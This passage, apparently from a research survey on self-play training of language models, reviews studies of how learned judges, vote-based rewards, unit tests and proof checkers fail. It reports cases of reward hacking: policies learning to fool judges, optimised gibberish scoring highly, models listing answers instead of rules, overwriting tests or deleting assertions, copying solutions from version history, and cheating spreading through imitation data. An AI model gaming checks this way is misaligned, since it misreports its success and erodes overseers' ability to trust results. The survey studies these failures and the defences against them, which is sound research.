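The errors carried over to larger judges and to judges from other companies. Even an ensemble that required three judges to agree accepted an average of 65 percent of the wrong answers across three runs, and the lowest rate was 55 percent.

Ensembles work well only when the judges make unrelated mistakes. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers, so if their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5 percent. But the same answers tend to fool all three, so together they accept about 36 percent. If training makes every wrong answer look convincing, that share rises to 73 percent.

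When Zhou used the ensemble's approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted similarly rose from 41 to 73 percent. A Qwen3-14B judge outside the ensemble accepted 85 percent, up from 56.

The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy may be smaller outside this experiment. It can never exceed the share of wrong answers, and Zhou kept accuracy low by making the policy answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning. When the policy could reason, it started at 84 percent accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where 89 percent of answers were already right, the acceptance rate did not exceed accuracy.

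However, self-play tends to create the conditions in which the gap can be large. R-Zero trains its challenger to write questions on which half of the solver's attempts agree, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner rewards its proposer most for tasks that the solver completes in one of eight attempts. If a judge supplied the reward for tasks solved one time in eight, it could overstate accuracy by as much as 87.5 percentage points.

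When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, reward hacking appeared in only three of five runs. It also occurred without training. On programming problems, selecting the program a judge rated highest out of 16 widened the gap between the judge's approval and actual success from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

### Making the judge answer first

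Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject anything uncertain helped little, and it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which it could see throughout, it accepted 1.2 percent. When a similar method was used as the reward, with the judge solving each question without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

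Having the judge answer the question first is the most effective defence in the study, but the judge must be able to solve the question. Qwen3-4B did so 93 percent of the time, presumably because it could reason as a judge when the policy could not. In programming, answering first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

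Zhou also notes that the method assumes the judge and the policy make largely independent errors. If one model plays both roles under the same conditions, it may well commit to the mistake it is supposed to catch, and the reward then resembles a vote among its own attempts. The method also needs a short answer to compare. Writing its own letter of condolence first, for example, gives the judge no simple way to decide whether the policy's letter is acceptable.

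### Judges under deliberate attack

Other studies test judges on answers chosen or designed to mislead them. Yu and colleagues tested formatting and tone as well as length, with 50 cases of each. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer, first without and then with a written rubric. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
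| GPT-4o-Mini | 24 → 66 | 40 → 52 | 48 → 74 | 37 → 64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62 → 78 | 50 → 76 | 50 → 70 | 54 → 75 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58 → 82 | 50 → 78 | 48 → 80 | 52 → 80 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60 → 80 | 38 → 80 | 54 → 80 | 51 → 80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40 → 80 | 52 → 80 | 62 → 90 | 51 → 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30 → 68 | 28 → 74 | 50 → 82 | 36 → 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56 → 76 | 46 → 82 | 48 → 94 | 50 → 84 |
| RM-R1 | 58 → 78 | 34 → 50 | 50 → 66 | 47 → 65 |
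| Nemotron-BRRM | 42 → 68 | 36 → 58 | 50 → 70 | 43 → 65 |

Without a rubric, no judge averaged more than 54 percent. Rubrics helped every judge on every kind of bias. The last two judges are purpose-built reward models, and even with a rubric they did worse than all the general models except GPT-4o-Mini. With 50 cases per cell, differences of several points could be chance, but the overall improvement is far too large for that.

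In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. Lawyers helped to write the legal questions, and the flawed legal answers were almost exactly as long as the good ones. Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of cases on average, but some did very badly on particular types of flaw. One preferred the good answer only 21 percent of the time when the flawed version left out the appropriate caveats. The researchers then edited each model's final scoring layer to make it less sensitive to such flaws, which raised accuracy on the targeted types by 21 points. They did not train a policy against the edited models, so it is unknown how long the repair would last.

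Reward models can give high scores to text that no reader would accept. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a model to search for nonsense that would score highly with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark. GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average, while two kinds of optimised gibberish averaged 33.6 and 43.8. Random text scored −3.4, so the reward model was overrating particular patterns that the search had found, rather than nonsense in general.

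An ordinary policy starts from fluent language and would almost never produce such text by chance, so training is unlikely to lead to it. The finding still matters for self-play because Chu and colleagues used this same reward model as the starting judge in *J-Zero*. Their policy improved on tests with known answers, so it was not just writing gibberish. But the judge's high benchmark rank does not explain why its reward worked.

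### When the judge is a vote

An agreement reward doesn't favor long or polished answers, but a model's attempts can agree for the wrong reasons. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B three sets of problems without their answers. The model made 32 attempts at each problem and trained on the agreement reward.

At first, accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled with all three training sets. With two of the sets, peak accuracy matched that from training on the true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, the model reached 75 percent of the performance from training on the true answers.

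After 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, accuracy collapsed, while the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Always giving the same answer maximizes the reward, because the reward measures how often the model's answers agree with each other. Training on easier problems collapsed in the same way after more than two passes through the data.

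*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* traces the early success of a reward with this flaw to the way training combines many questions in one update. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. The errors from wrong labels largely cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful signal grows in proportion to that number. With 256 questions, the errors are 16 times smaller relative to the signal than with one.

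In the study's measurements on five models, votes and true answers pushed the weights in the same direction, within measurement error. Randomly flipping up to 30 percent of the correct labels did not change that direction. But when the same share of labels was flipped by a rule that mislabeled the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the weights were no longer pushed in that direction.

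The distinction helps explain both kinds of failure. A learned judge that overrates length makes the same mistake on every question, and the study found that a learned reward model did measurably worse than the vote. A model that has started giving one answer to everything also makes the same mistake everywhere, so its errors no longer cancel. Votes closely matched the true answers at each point the researchers examined, but training on true answers still gave better results in the end.

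### Penalties and stopping early

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard, but the evidence for it is weak. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like early stopping. The policy moved less from its starting point, but its true reward at any given distance was no higher. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the reference judge rated stories highest under the weakest penalty, with a peak rating of 1,122 compared with 357 under the strongest. The strongest penalty probably held the policy back before the training judge's errors became important, so a penalty might still be useful in longer runs.

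KL penalties have not been enough on their own to prevent failures in self-play. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed despite a small penalty. Zhou trained with DPO, which has a penalty built in, and the policy still learned to deceive the judge. A stronger penalty might have prevented both failures, but it would also have limited how much the policy could learn.

Stopping early worked better. On DAPO, performance peaked at almost the same step on several tests, so Shafayat and colleagues could find the peak using the true answers to only 1 percent of the problems. When they took the votes once, from the starting model, instead of updating them throughout, training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy. Keeping only the easiest third of the problems, as measured by how strongly the model's attempts agreed, delayed the collapse and brought results close to those from training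 on the full set with true answers. A proposer that seeks out hard questions does the opposite, and R-Zero's labels got worse as its questions got harder.

Stopping early requires an outside measure of quality, because the judge's own scores are usually still rising when training should stop. In mathematics, a few problems with known answers are enough. For creative writing or advice, someone would have to collect human judgements throughout the run.

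### Rubrics and retraining

Yu and colleagues found their improvement with judges grading fixed answers, but a rubric can fare worse once a policy trains on it. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that policies learn to satisfy a rubric's literal wording while the overall quality of their answers declines. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* hides randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the policy cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. Both methods are for ordinary reinforcement learning. The closest equivalent in the self-play systems described so far is Language Self-Play's quality score, which gave no weight to factual accuracy.

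Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers addresses the cause of the problem more directly, because it keeps those answers within the judge's experience. The formula of Gao and colleagues predicts how much it could help. If researchers split a run of total distance d into k equal parts and train a new judge before each, the true reward increases by

β · d · log k

In the worked example, the true reward at d = 6 was 0.62. Using four judges instead of one would raise it by 0.5 × 6 × log 4, or about 4.2. This prediction makes generous assumptions, chiefly that every new judge is as good as the first and was trained on fresh human labels.

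Self-play has no fresh human labels, so Chu and colleagues created new labels in two ways. They ranked the solver's answer above the challenger's, and they ranked an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one written in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with 88 percent of the solver-over-challenger rankings at the start, but its agreement fell to about 66 percent as the questions got harder. It agreed with only 21 percent of the subtask rankings at first, but with more than half from the fourth round and 70 to 80 percent later. The subtask labels therefore became more reliable as the solver-over-challenger labels became less reliable.

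With this retraining, scores rose for all ten rounds, long after the version with a frozen judge had levelled off. This is the strongest evidence that a learned judge can keep up with self-play. But Chu and colleagues stopped each method once its test scores began to drop and plotted it only up to its best point, so the results cannot show whether the frozen judge would eventually have caused a collapse. Ten rounds also amount to only 150 training steps for the solver, and Shafayat and colleagues' model was still improving at that stage, though steps in different systems are not directly comparable.

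Wang and colleagues are more sceptical. They conclude that a judge still needs human preference data from outside the loop, and warn that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may settle into reward hacking that is harder to detect. *J-Zero* is consistent with the first point, since its judge began as a reward model already trained on a large set of preferences. The prover-verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues also support the need for outside information. Their retrained judge eventually withstood every attack they tried, but it learned from solutions they had labelled using known answers.

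### What would vindicate learned judges

The evidence so far is against relying on a frozen judge for a long training run. It is much less clear that a retrained judge must fail, because nobody has trained against one for long enough while measuring quality independently.

In a convincing test, the proposer would be free to change the questions, and the solver would train only on the judge's scores. Training would continue well past the point where a parallel run with a frozen judge starts producing worse answers. The researchers would mix in questions with hidden answers, particularly ones the solver usually gets wrong, and check whether the judge accepts a growing share of the errors. For open-ended tasks, people would compare answers from early and late versions of the solver without knowing which version wrote each one. The researchers would not use these verdicts to train the judge or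 decide when to stop.

Learned judges would pass the test that matters for self-play if, over several such runs, people kept preferring the later answers and the judge did not accept more of the hidden errors. A higher score from the training judge, better accuracy on a fixed benchmark, or agreement among several judges would not be enough, because all three have risen or held up in experiments where the answers did not improve.

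## Whether checking the answers correctly is enough

Persuasive writing doesn't improve the result of a program run or a proof check, so these methods avoid the main weakness of learned judges. Self-play can still go wrong in three other ways: the solver can pass the check without doing the task, the proposer can earn its reward with problems that teach the solver nothing, and faulty tasks can get into the training data.

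### Solvers that pass the check without doing the task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The check applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts the rule if it gives the correct direction for every train.

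A model can pass this check by listing the answers: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on. Such a list contains no rule, so it cannot predict the direction of a new train. To catch such lists, the researchers also ran each answer on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, but the list fails because "train 0" no longer refers to anything.

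The table shows results for the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is the score each model would have received from the original check alone.

| Model | Found a rule, percent | Listed answers, percent | Original check, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 8 |
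| GPT-5 Nano | 3 | 74 | 77 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The weakest of the GPT-5 models would have ranked first under the original check. More than 90% of the lists appeared in the harder half of the puzzles, and GPT-5 Mini produced more of them when it reasoned for longer. Some lists were disguised as rules. In one, GPT-5 wrote only that a train goes east if it contains one of several named cars.

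Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in the check that supplied the reward. With the original check as the reward, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renaming check levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the renaming check as the reward, almost no gap appeared. This is better evidence than the comparison between finished models, where Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. The hidden examples in the Absolute Zero Reasoner's induction tasks serve a similar purpose to the renaming check.

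### Cheating that spreads through training data

A model that can edit the files around its task can go beyond listing the answers and change the check itself. Helff and colleagues describe reports from 2025, including ones by Baker and colleagues and by the evaluation group METR, of models that overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions or ended a program early to get a passing score.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying this. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can rewrite both. It can therefore pass by finding a correct expression, by changing the target to match an expression it can compute, or by making the test always return "true". The reward depends only on the test, but the researchers can check the arithmetic against the original numbers.

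Of eight models trained this way, two learned to cheat and six got better at the arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that did not cheat to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of those solutions cheated, because o4-mini had sometimes rigged the test when it could not find an answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems, and its arithmetic got worse as it cheated more. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat. Llama-3.2-3B mostly did not cheat after training on this small share of rigged solutions, but it eventually cheated about 80 percent of the time when 5 percent of a set of 2,000 examples were rigged.

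The researchers had filtered o4-mini's solutions in the usual way, keeping those that passed the test. That filter cannot remove rigged solutions, since they pass too. Several self-play methods use the same filter on the solver's own answers, so answers that exploit a loophole in one round can become training examples for the next. A sound proof checker prevents this, but a test suite may not.

The Qwen model that had imitated o4-mini also learned a particular way to cheat from the examples. It almost always rewrote the test, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. Khalifa and colleagues found that the cheating carried over to ordinary programming benchmarks, where models copied expected outputs from the visible tests into their programs. GPT-5 Nano identified these cases, so the count depends on its judgement.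 *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examines a related case, in which one coding agent passes a hack to another.

The most capable models also look for loopholes when they get stuck. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), frontier coding models search a project's version history for the later change that contains the solution. They usually make an honest attempt first and search once it stalls, and they seldom search on easy problems. In self-play, the proposer's reward favours problems that the solver often fails, and cheating is most common on those problems.

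### Partial credit and the wrong objective

A solver can also exploit a check that gives partial credit for close answers. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a model answers questions about simulated physical events and earns a higher reward the closer its answer is to the correct one. In a simple self-play version, the model's predictions of how events would unfold earned an average reward of 0.37, though none was exactly right in 100 rounds. Its answers to two other types of question earned 0.66 and 0.79 on average, with less than 7 percent exactly right. The model had settled on stock answers, such as saying that an object started at rest or picking the middle value for an unknown quantity.

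An exact calculation also fails if it measures the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models in small grid worlds with a visible score and a hidden score that reflected what the designers wanted. In one world, the short route to the goal crosses a hazardous area. GPT-5-mini took that route whether or not a supervisor was present, and averaged 28 on the visible score and 13 on the hidden one. Training smaller models on the visible score widened the gap between the two scores, because the models settled on a high-scoring route before they had tried a safe one.

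### When an imperfect check is good enough

An imperfect check does not always lead to cheating. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a model with a separate verifier for each theorem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the verifiers, which use simplifications that could in principle give wrong verdicts. An audit of their verdicts on the trained model's answers found no mistakes caused by a faulty verifier and no sign of reward hacking.

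As with learned judges and majority votes, the effect of a verifier's errors seems to depend on whether they follow a pattern. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites evidence that the pattern of these errors, more than their overall rate, determines whether training collapses or only levels off early.

Developers can search for such patterns before training begins. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated many kinds of wrong answer and compared a checker's verdicts with those of a stricter version. Ray found that an existing open-source checker for mathematics accepted partial answers. However, the method can find only the kinds of error that someone thinks to generate, and a solver that tries millions of answers during training may find others.

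### Self-Guided Self-Play

A sound proof checker closes these loopholes for the solver, but a valid proof can still be a proof of a worthless theorem. Bailey and colleagues studied how this affects a proposer over a much longer run than earlier self-play experiments. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, has three roles that all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs:

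- The solver tries to prove the target theorems and the proposer's theorems, and Lean checks every proof.
- The proposer sees a target that the solver has not yet proved, and writes a simpler, related theorem.
- The guide rates the new theorem. Its weights stay fixed during the run.

The solver attempts each theorem eight times. The first part of the proposer's reward is the share of attempts that fail, but it is 0 if all eight fail or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent in the batch.

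The guide supplies the second part. It rates the theorem's relevance to the target, r, from 0 to 5, and the complexity of its conclusion, c, from 0 to 4. It also sets d to 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and to 0 otherwise. The guide's score is

max(0, r + (2 − c) + (1 − d))

or 0 whenever c is 3 or 4. The system multiplies the two parts and rescales the results within each batch.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed, and the guide gives the theorem 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no unnecessary premises. The guide's score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward before rescaling is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. Another theorem, which only one attempt proves, would get 0.875 for difficulty, but if its conclusion combines several unrelated claims, the guide's score is 0, and so is the reward. Language Self-Play added its quality score to the rest of the reward, so a question could make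 up for poor quality by being hard, which multiplication prevents.

### The run on 3,323 theorems

Bailey and colleagues took 5,000 machine-translated problems and removed those that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove. The remaining 3,323 served as targets for about 200 rounds. They counted a target as solved once the solver had proved it at any point, then fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

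Here C is the number of texts generated so far, R₀ is the share of targets solved at the start, and A is the share the curve approaches if training continues indefinitely. C_mid is the value of C at which the model reaches half of its eventual gain, and B sets how quickly it makes the rest.

The fitted ceiling A was 7 percent higher for self-play than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. Self-play also solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 targets that the ordinary run never solved. After 6.3 million generated texts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same model did with four attempts at each. That last comparison favours self-play, because the smaller model had practised on these theorems for many rounds.

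The researchers then removed the guide and left the proposer with only the difficulty reward. More than 80 percent of its theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. The "or" form probably earned high rewards because a proof needs to establish only one part. Such a theorem is therefore often provable, but the solver may spend most of its attempts on the wrong part, which produces the low but non-zero solve rate that the reward favours.

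Without the guide, the solver had more usable theorems to practise on but proved fewer targets. The fitted ceiling was 65.5 percent without the guide and 67.1 percent with it. This 1.6-point difference is only a little larger than the 1.1 points by which the estimate varied when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The guide clearly improved the theorems, but it had little effect on what the solver eventually learned.

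Showing the proposer an unsolved target apparently mattered more. A proposer with neither the targets nor the guide wrote many difficult theorems, yet the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the proposer had the targets but no guide, the solver did much better. With a frozen proposer that saw the targets, the solver's results fell between these two, because it soon mastered the kinds of theorem that proposer could write.

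The solver can also hold the proposer back. When Bailey and colleagues switched the solver to CISPO, a common training method, its answers quickly lost variety. It then proved a given theorem on nearly every attempt or on none, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. With no signal to learn from, the proposer stopped improving, and the final result was about the same as without self-play.

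### A judge that never grades proofs

The guide is itself a model's judgement, so the proposer may be able to fool it, a problem that proof checkers avoid. But this would only make the solver waste time on poor theorems, and the solver would still get no reward for a false proof.

Bailey and colleagues also shaped the guide's judgement by revising its instructions after a long trial run, so that it gave lower scores to theorems with the flaws they had noticed. The guide therefore protects mainly against flaws they had already seen. Its scores stayed high throughout the main run, but that is weak evidence, because they would also be high if the guide were wrongly approving flawed theorems. The low share of "or" statements and the growing number of solved targets are better evidence, since neither is measured using the guide's scores.

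Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen guide will not be enough for the hardest problems. They suggest training it on labels that record which theorems were soon followed by a proof of their target. These labels would come from Lean's proof checks rather than the guide's own judgments. Outside information of this kind has helped learned judges elsewhere.

### CompassPlay and the incentive to copy

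Another option is to measure a task's usefulness instead of asking a model to rate it. Two tasks with the same solve rate can teach the solver different things, but a reward based on difficulty scores them the same. *CompassPlay* compares the changes each task would make to the solver.

For any task with a verified solution, a computer can calculate the gradient, which describes how each of the model's weights affects its error on that solution. Call the gradient for a proposed task g, and the average gradient for a set of reference problems g_ref. If training takes a small step of size η on the proposed task, the error on the reference problems falls by approximately

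η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩

where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. This number also grows when g is simply large, so *CompassPlay* divides by the lengths of both gradients. The reward is then the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if practising the task changes the model in exactly the direction that the reference problems call for, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

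In the programming experiment, *CompassPlay* used a reference set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. Its average accuracy was 58.4 percent in coding and 50.4 percent in mathematics, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 percent for the Absolute Zero reward. The comparison somewhat favours *CompassPlay*, because its reference problems are human-written and each run used about a third more computing time. At an equal budget of 69 GPU-hours, it led by 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics, and the mathematics lead is small compared with the variation between runs.

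The theorem-proving experiment used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 targets but no outside reference problems. The proposer saw a seed theorem that the solver had already proved, and the seed's proof served as the reference. The easiest way to write a theorem whose gradient matches the seed's is to copy the seed. By round 75, 96 percent of the eligible theorems were near-copies of their seeds. Under an ordinary difficulty reward, the share was below 1 percent by round 40. In one audited round, 77.5 percent of the theorems were exact copies apart from the names.

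Lean checked every one of these theorems correctly, since a renamed theorem is as true as the original. The fault was in the proposer's reward, which *CompassPlay* corrects by multiplying the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J. J is the number of distinct symbols that the theorem and its seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. If they share 12 symbols out of 15, J is 0.8, and the theorem keeps only a fifth of its reward. With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5 percent from round 60 to round 150.

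| Proposer's reward | Near-copies in round 115, percent | Targets solved, relative to difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71 | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0 | −7.9 |
| Cosine and novelty | 0 | +13.6 |

The last column is an average over rounds 15 to 115. After 150 rounds, the version with the combined reward had solved 2,031 targets, and the version with the difficulty reward had solved 2,010. The combined-reward version had reached 2,010 by round 93, with 40 percent fewer GPU-hours. Each version ran only once, so the lead of 21 targets could be chance. The copying seems to have wasted effort without doing much damage, because the version that copied most still kept up with the difficulty-reward version.

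### Faulty tasks in the training data

A proposer can also write tasks that, unlike copied and contrived theorems, have no definite answer. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that these tasks do much more harm. They used Qwen3-4B-Base in a system modelled on the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which the solver predicts what a Python program will output, and varied three parts of the system.

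The researchers varied three parts of the training setup. The first was the data gate, a filter on which proposed tasks enter training. With the gate on, a program was admitted only if it ran and gave the same output twice, while with it off, anything in a readable format was admitted. The second was the solver's reward, which depended either on the output from running the program or on agreement among the solver's 16 attempts. The third was the proposer's reward, which was higher for tasks the solver got wrong, judged against either the output from running the program or the output the proposer had claimed.

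The experiments were repeated in a much simpler language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. The untrained model scored 53 percent in this language, compared with 14 percent in Python.

| Data gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python, percent | Simple language, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Executed output | Executed output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Executed output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
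| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Executed output | Executed output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Its own claim | Executed output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Executed output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

Every run with the gate on was stable. In Python, every run without it collapsed, even when executed outputs supplied both rewards.

The solvers trained on agreement collapsed because they learned to give the same answer on every attempt, right or wrong. In Python, the gap between their agreement reward and their true accuracy reached almost 1, its maximum, within about 200 steps. The gap also grew in the simple language but stayed smaller.

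The solvers trained on executed outputs failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the training data filled up with programs whose output can change from one run to the next, for example because Python does not always list the members of a set in the same order. The "correct" answer to such a task is whichever output appeared when the program was run, and the solver cannot predict it by reasoning. That explains why the solvers stopped learning, but it is less clear why they also lost nearly all the ability they had at the start.

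The simple language cannot express such programs because it has no randomness, decimals or unordered collections, and every valid expression returns a single whole number. The interpreter therefore serves the same purpose as the gate, and solvers trained on executed outputs stayed close to their starting score. The test had only 150 expressions, so the 58 percent score in one of these runs is statistically indistinguishable from the 60 percent in a run with the gate.

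### How far the gate can help

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The second claim holds for the Python experiments, but the first is too strong as a general rule. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on agreement, and it collapsed even though most of its competition problems would presumably have passed any test of validity. Agreement may be safer when the task is to predict a program's output. The gate also runs every program, so information from execution still influences the training even when the reward does not use it.

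When the gate was off and the solver was trained on agreement, training surprisingly collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used accurate outputs. Pu and colleagues think that accurate outputs led the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts most easily agree. Both runs ended near zero, so using accurate outputs changed only how fast training collapsed.

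The researchers also tested leaky gates, using agreement for the solver and the proposer's own claims for the proposer.

| Faulty programs admitted, percent | Accuracy at predicting outputs, percent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4 |
| 5 | 66.8 |
| 20 | 65.1 |
| 40 | 0.4 |

Problems appeared in the training data well before they appeared in these scores. At 5 percent leakage, the gap between agreement and accuracy had already risen from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40 percent, the model could barely predict outputs, but this collapse was not visible in its average over a broader mix of tests, which was 32.9 percent, slightly higher than at the start.

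In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let in 5 percent of faulty programs. By step 500, accuracy was 48 percent, compared with 69 percent when the gate stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of a constant 5 percent leak, and suggests that runs vary a lot.

A strict gate does not keep the solver improving either. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of proposals entered the training data, mainly because few were still of suitable difficulty, and progress stalled. Contrived "or" statements and renamed seeds would also pass a gate that tests only whether a task has a definite answer.

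### Three explanations for plateaus

Bailey and colleagues blame plateaus mainly on the proposer's reward, and *CompassPlay* also emphasizes this cause. Pu and colleagues blame the data that enter training. A third view is that the system runs out of new things to learn.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines learnable information as structure that a model of a given size and computing budget can extract from data and reuse. Trivial tasks and random noise both contain little of it. The paper estimates it by comparing how well a model predicts each piece of text before and after training on it. If the probability the model gives a word rises from one in eight to one in two, that word contributes log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2 bits.

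In small experiments with the Absolute Zero Reasoner's three task types, stronger proposers produced data with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained the most. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated instead of growing. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good reward is necessary but not sufficient. They recommend keeping the proposer up to date with the solver, increasing the model's capacity during training, and adding outside material.

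This argument depends on limiting the model's computing budget. Without that limit, one could object that AlphaZero improved enormously with no information beyond the rules of chess. The rules determine the best move in every position, but working it out takes computation, and self-play can turn that computation into skill. Liu and colleagues accept that a closed system can improve this way for a time. They also concede that their measure is new and that not everything learnable is useful.

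Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turned a similar idea into a warning signal. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers and test how well it predicts the next round's. Their measure is

C_t = (average prediction error on round t) − (average prediction error on round t − 1)

A C_t value near zero means that the new round looks much like earlier ones. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, C_t reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43.0 percent in round 4 before falling to 28.9 percent. Over the same period, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4 to 55.6 percent, so it no longer found some solutions it used to find.

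In all six self-play and self-training methods that Wang and colleagues tested, the measure fell below their threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once it had stayed below the threshold for two rounds raised average final accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 percent, within a point of the accuracy at the best possible stopping time. When they continued their own method with selected outside data, its mathematics average rose by a further 2.1 points.

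A fall in C_t is a useful warning, but it does not identify the cause. C_t would also fall if a badly designed reward led the proposer to copy old theorems, or if a missing gate let the solver settle on one answer to every problem. A high C_t does not guarantee that the data are useful either, because the first batch of contrived "or" statements would also look new. The gain from outside data is consistent with the information view, but good extra problems might help regardless of what caused the plateau.

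The three explanations may be correct for different runs. Pu and colleagues' models collapsed within a few hundred steps because of faulty data, while the "or" statements took over only after about four million generated texts.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

No experiment has yet tested all three explanations on the same system. Bailey and colleagues' setup would suit one, because Lean rules out false proofs and the guide's score can serve either as a reward or as a gate. Four versions would start from the same model and use the same training method for the solver, one that keeps its answers varied:

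- **Baseline.** The proposer earns the difficulty reward, and the solver trains on every theorem it can prove.
- **Guide as reward.** The guide's score multiplies the proposer's reward but excludes nothing from training.
- **Guide as gate.** The proposer earns only the difficulty reward, and the solver trains only on theorems that the guide rates highly.
- **Outside material.** The baseline proposer also sees new human-written theorems in every round. In a matching control run, it sees the same number of theorems written by a frozen copy of the starting model.

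If the reward is at fault, using the guide as a reward should work better than using it as a gate, because the gated proposer would keep writing contrived theorems and the gate would leave the solver fewer and fewer to practise on. If the data are at fault, the gate should do at least as well as the reward. If the system is running out of new information, both uses of the guide should level off at about the same point as the baseline, and only the human-written theorems should raise that point. The control run would show whether these theorems help because they come from outside or only because they add variety.

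The runs would have to continue well past the baseline's plateau and use several random seeds, because the differences found so far are often only a point or two. The final test should use theorems that no version was trained on, with hundreds of attempts at each. Otherwise a solver that had only become more reliable on familiar problems could be mistaken for one that had learned to solve new ones.

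## Whether self-play can leave the domains that can be checked

Yu and colleagues say self-play is concentrated in checkable domains because of the "verifier's law", which holds that progress on a task depends on how easy the task is to verify. Long projects such as scientific research are harder still, because useful feedback is rare and slow, and it may take many experiments before anyone knows what would count as success.

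Researchers can extend self-play to tasks that lack an exact check by finding one or by training without it. The first approach has made more progress, and its results are easier to trust.

### Long tasks in simulated worlds

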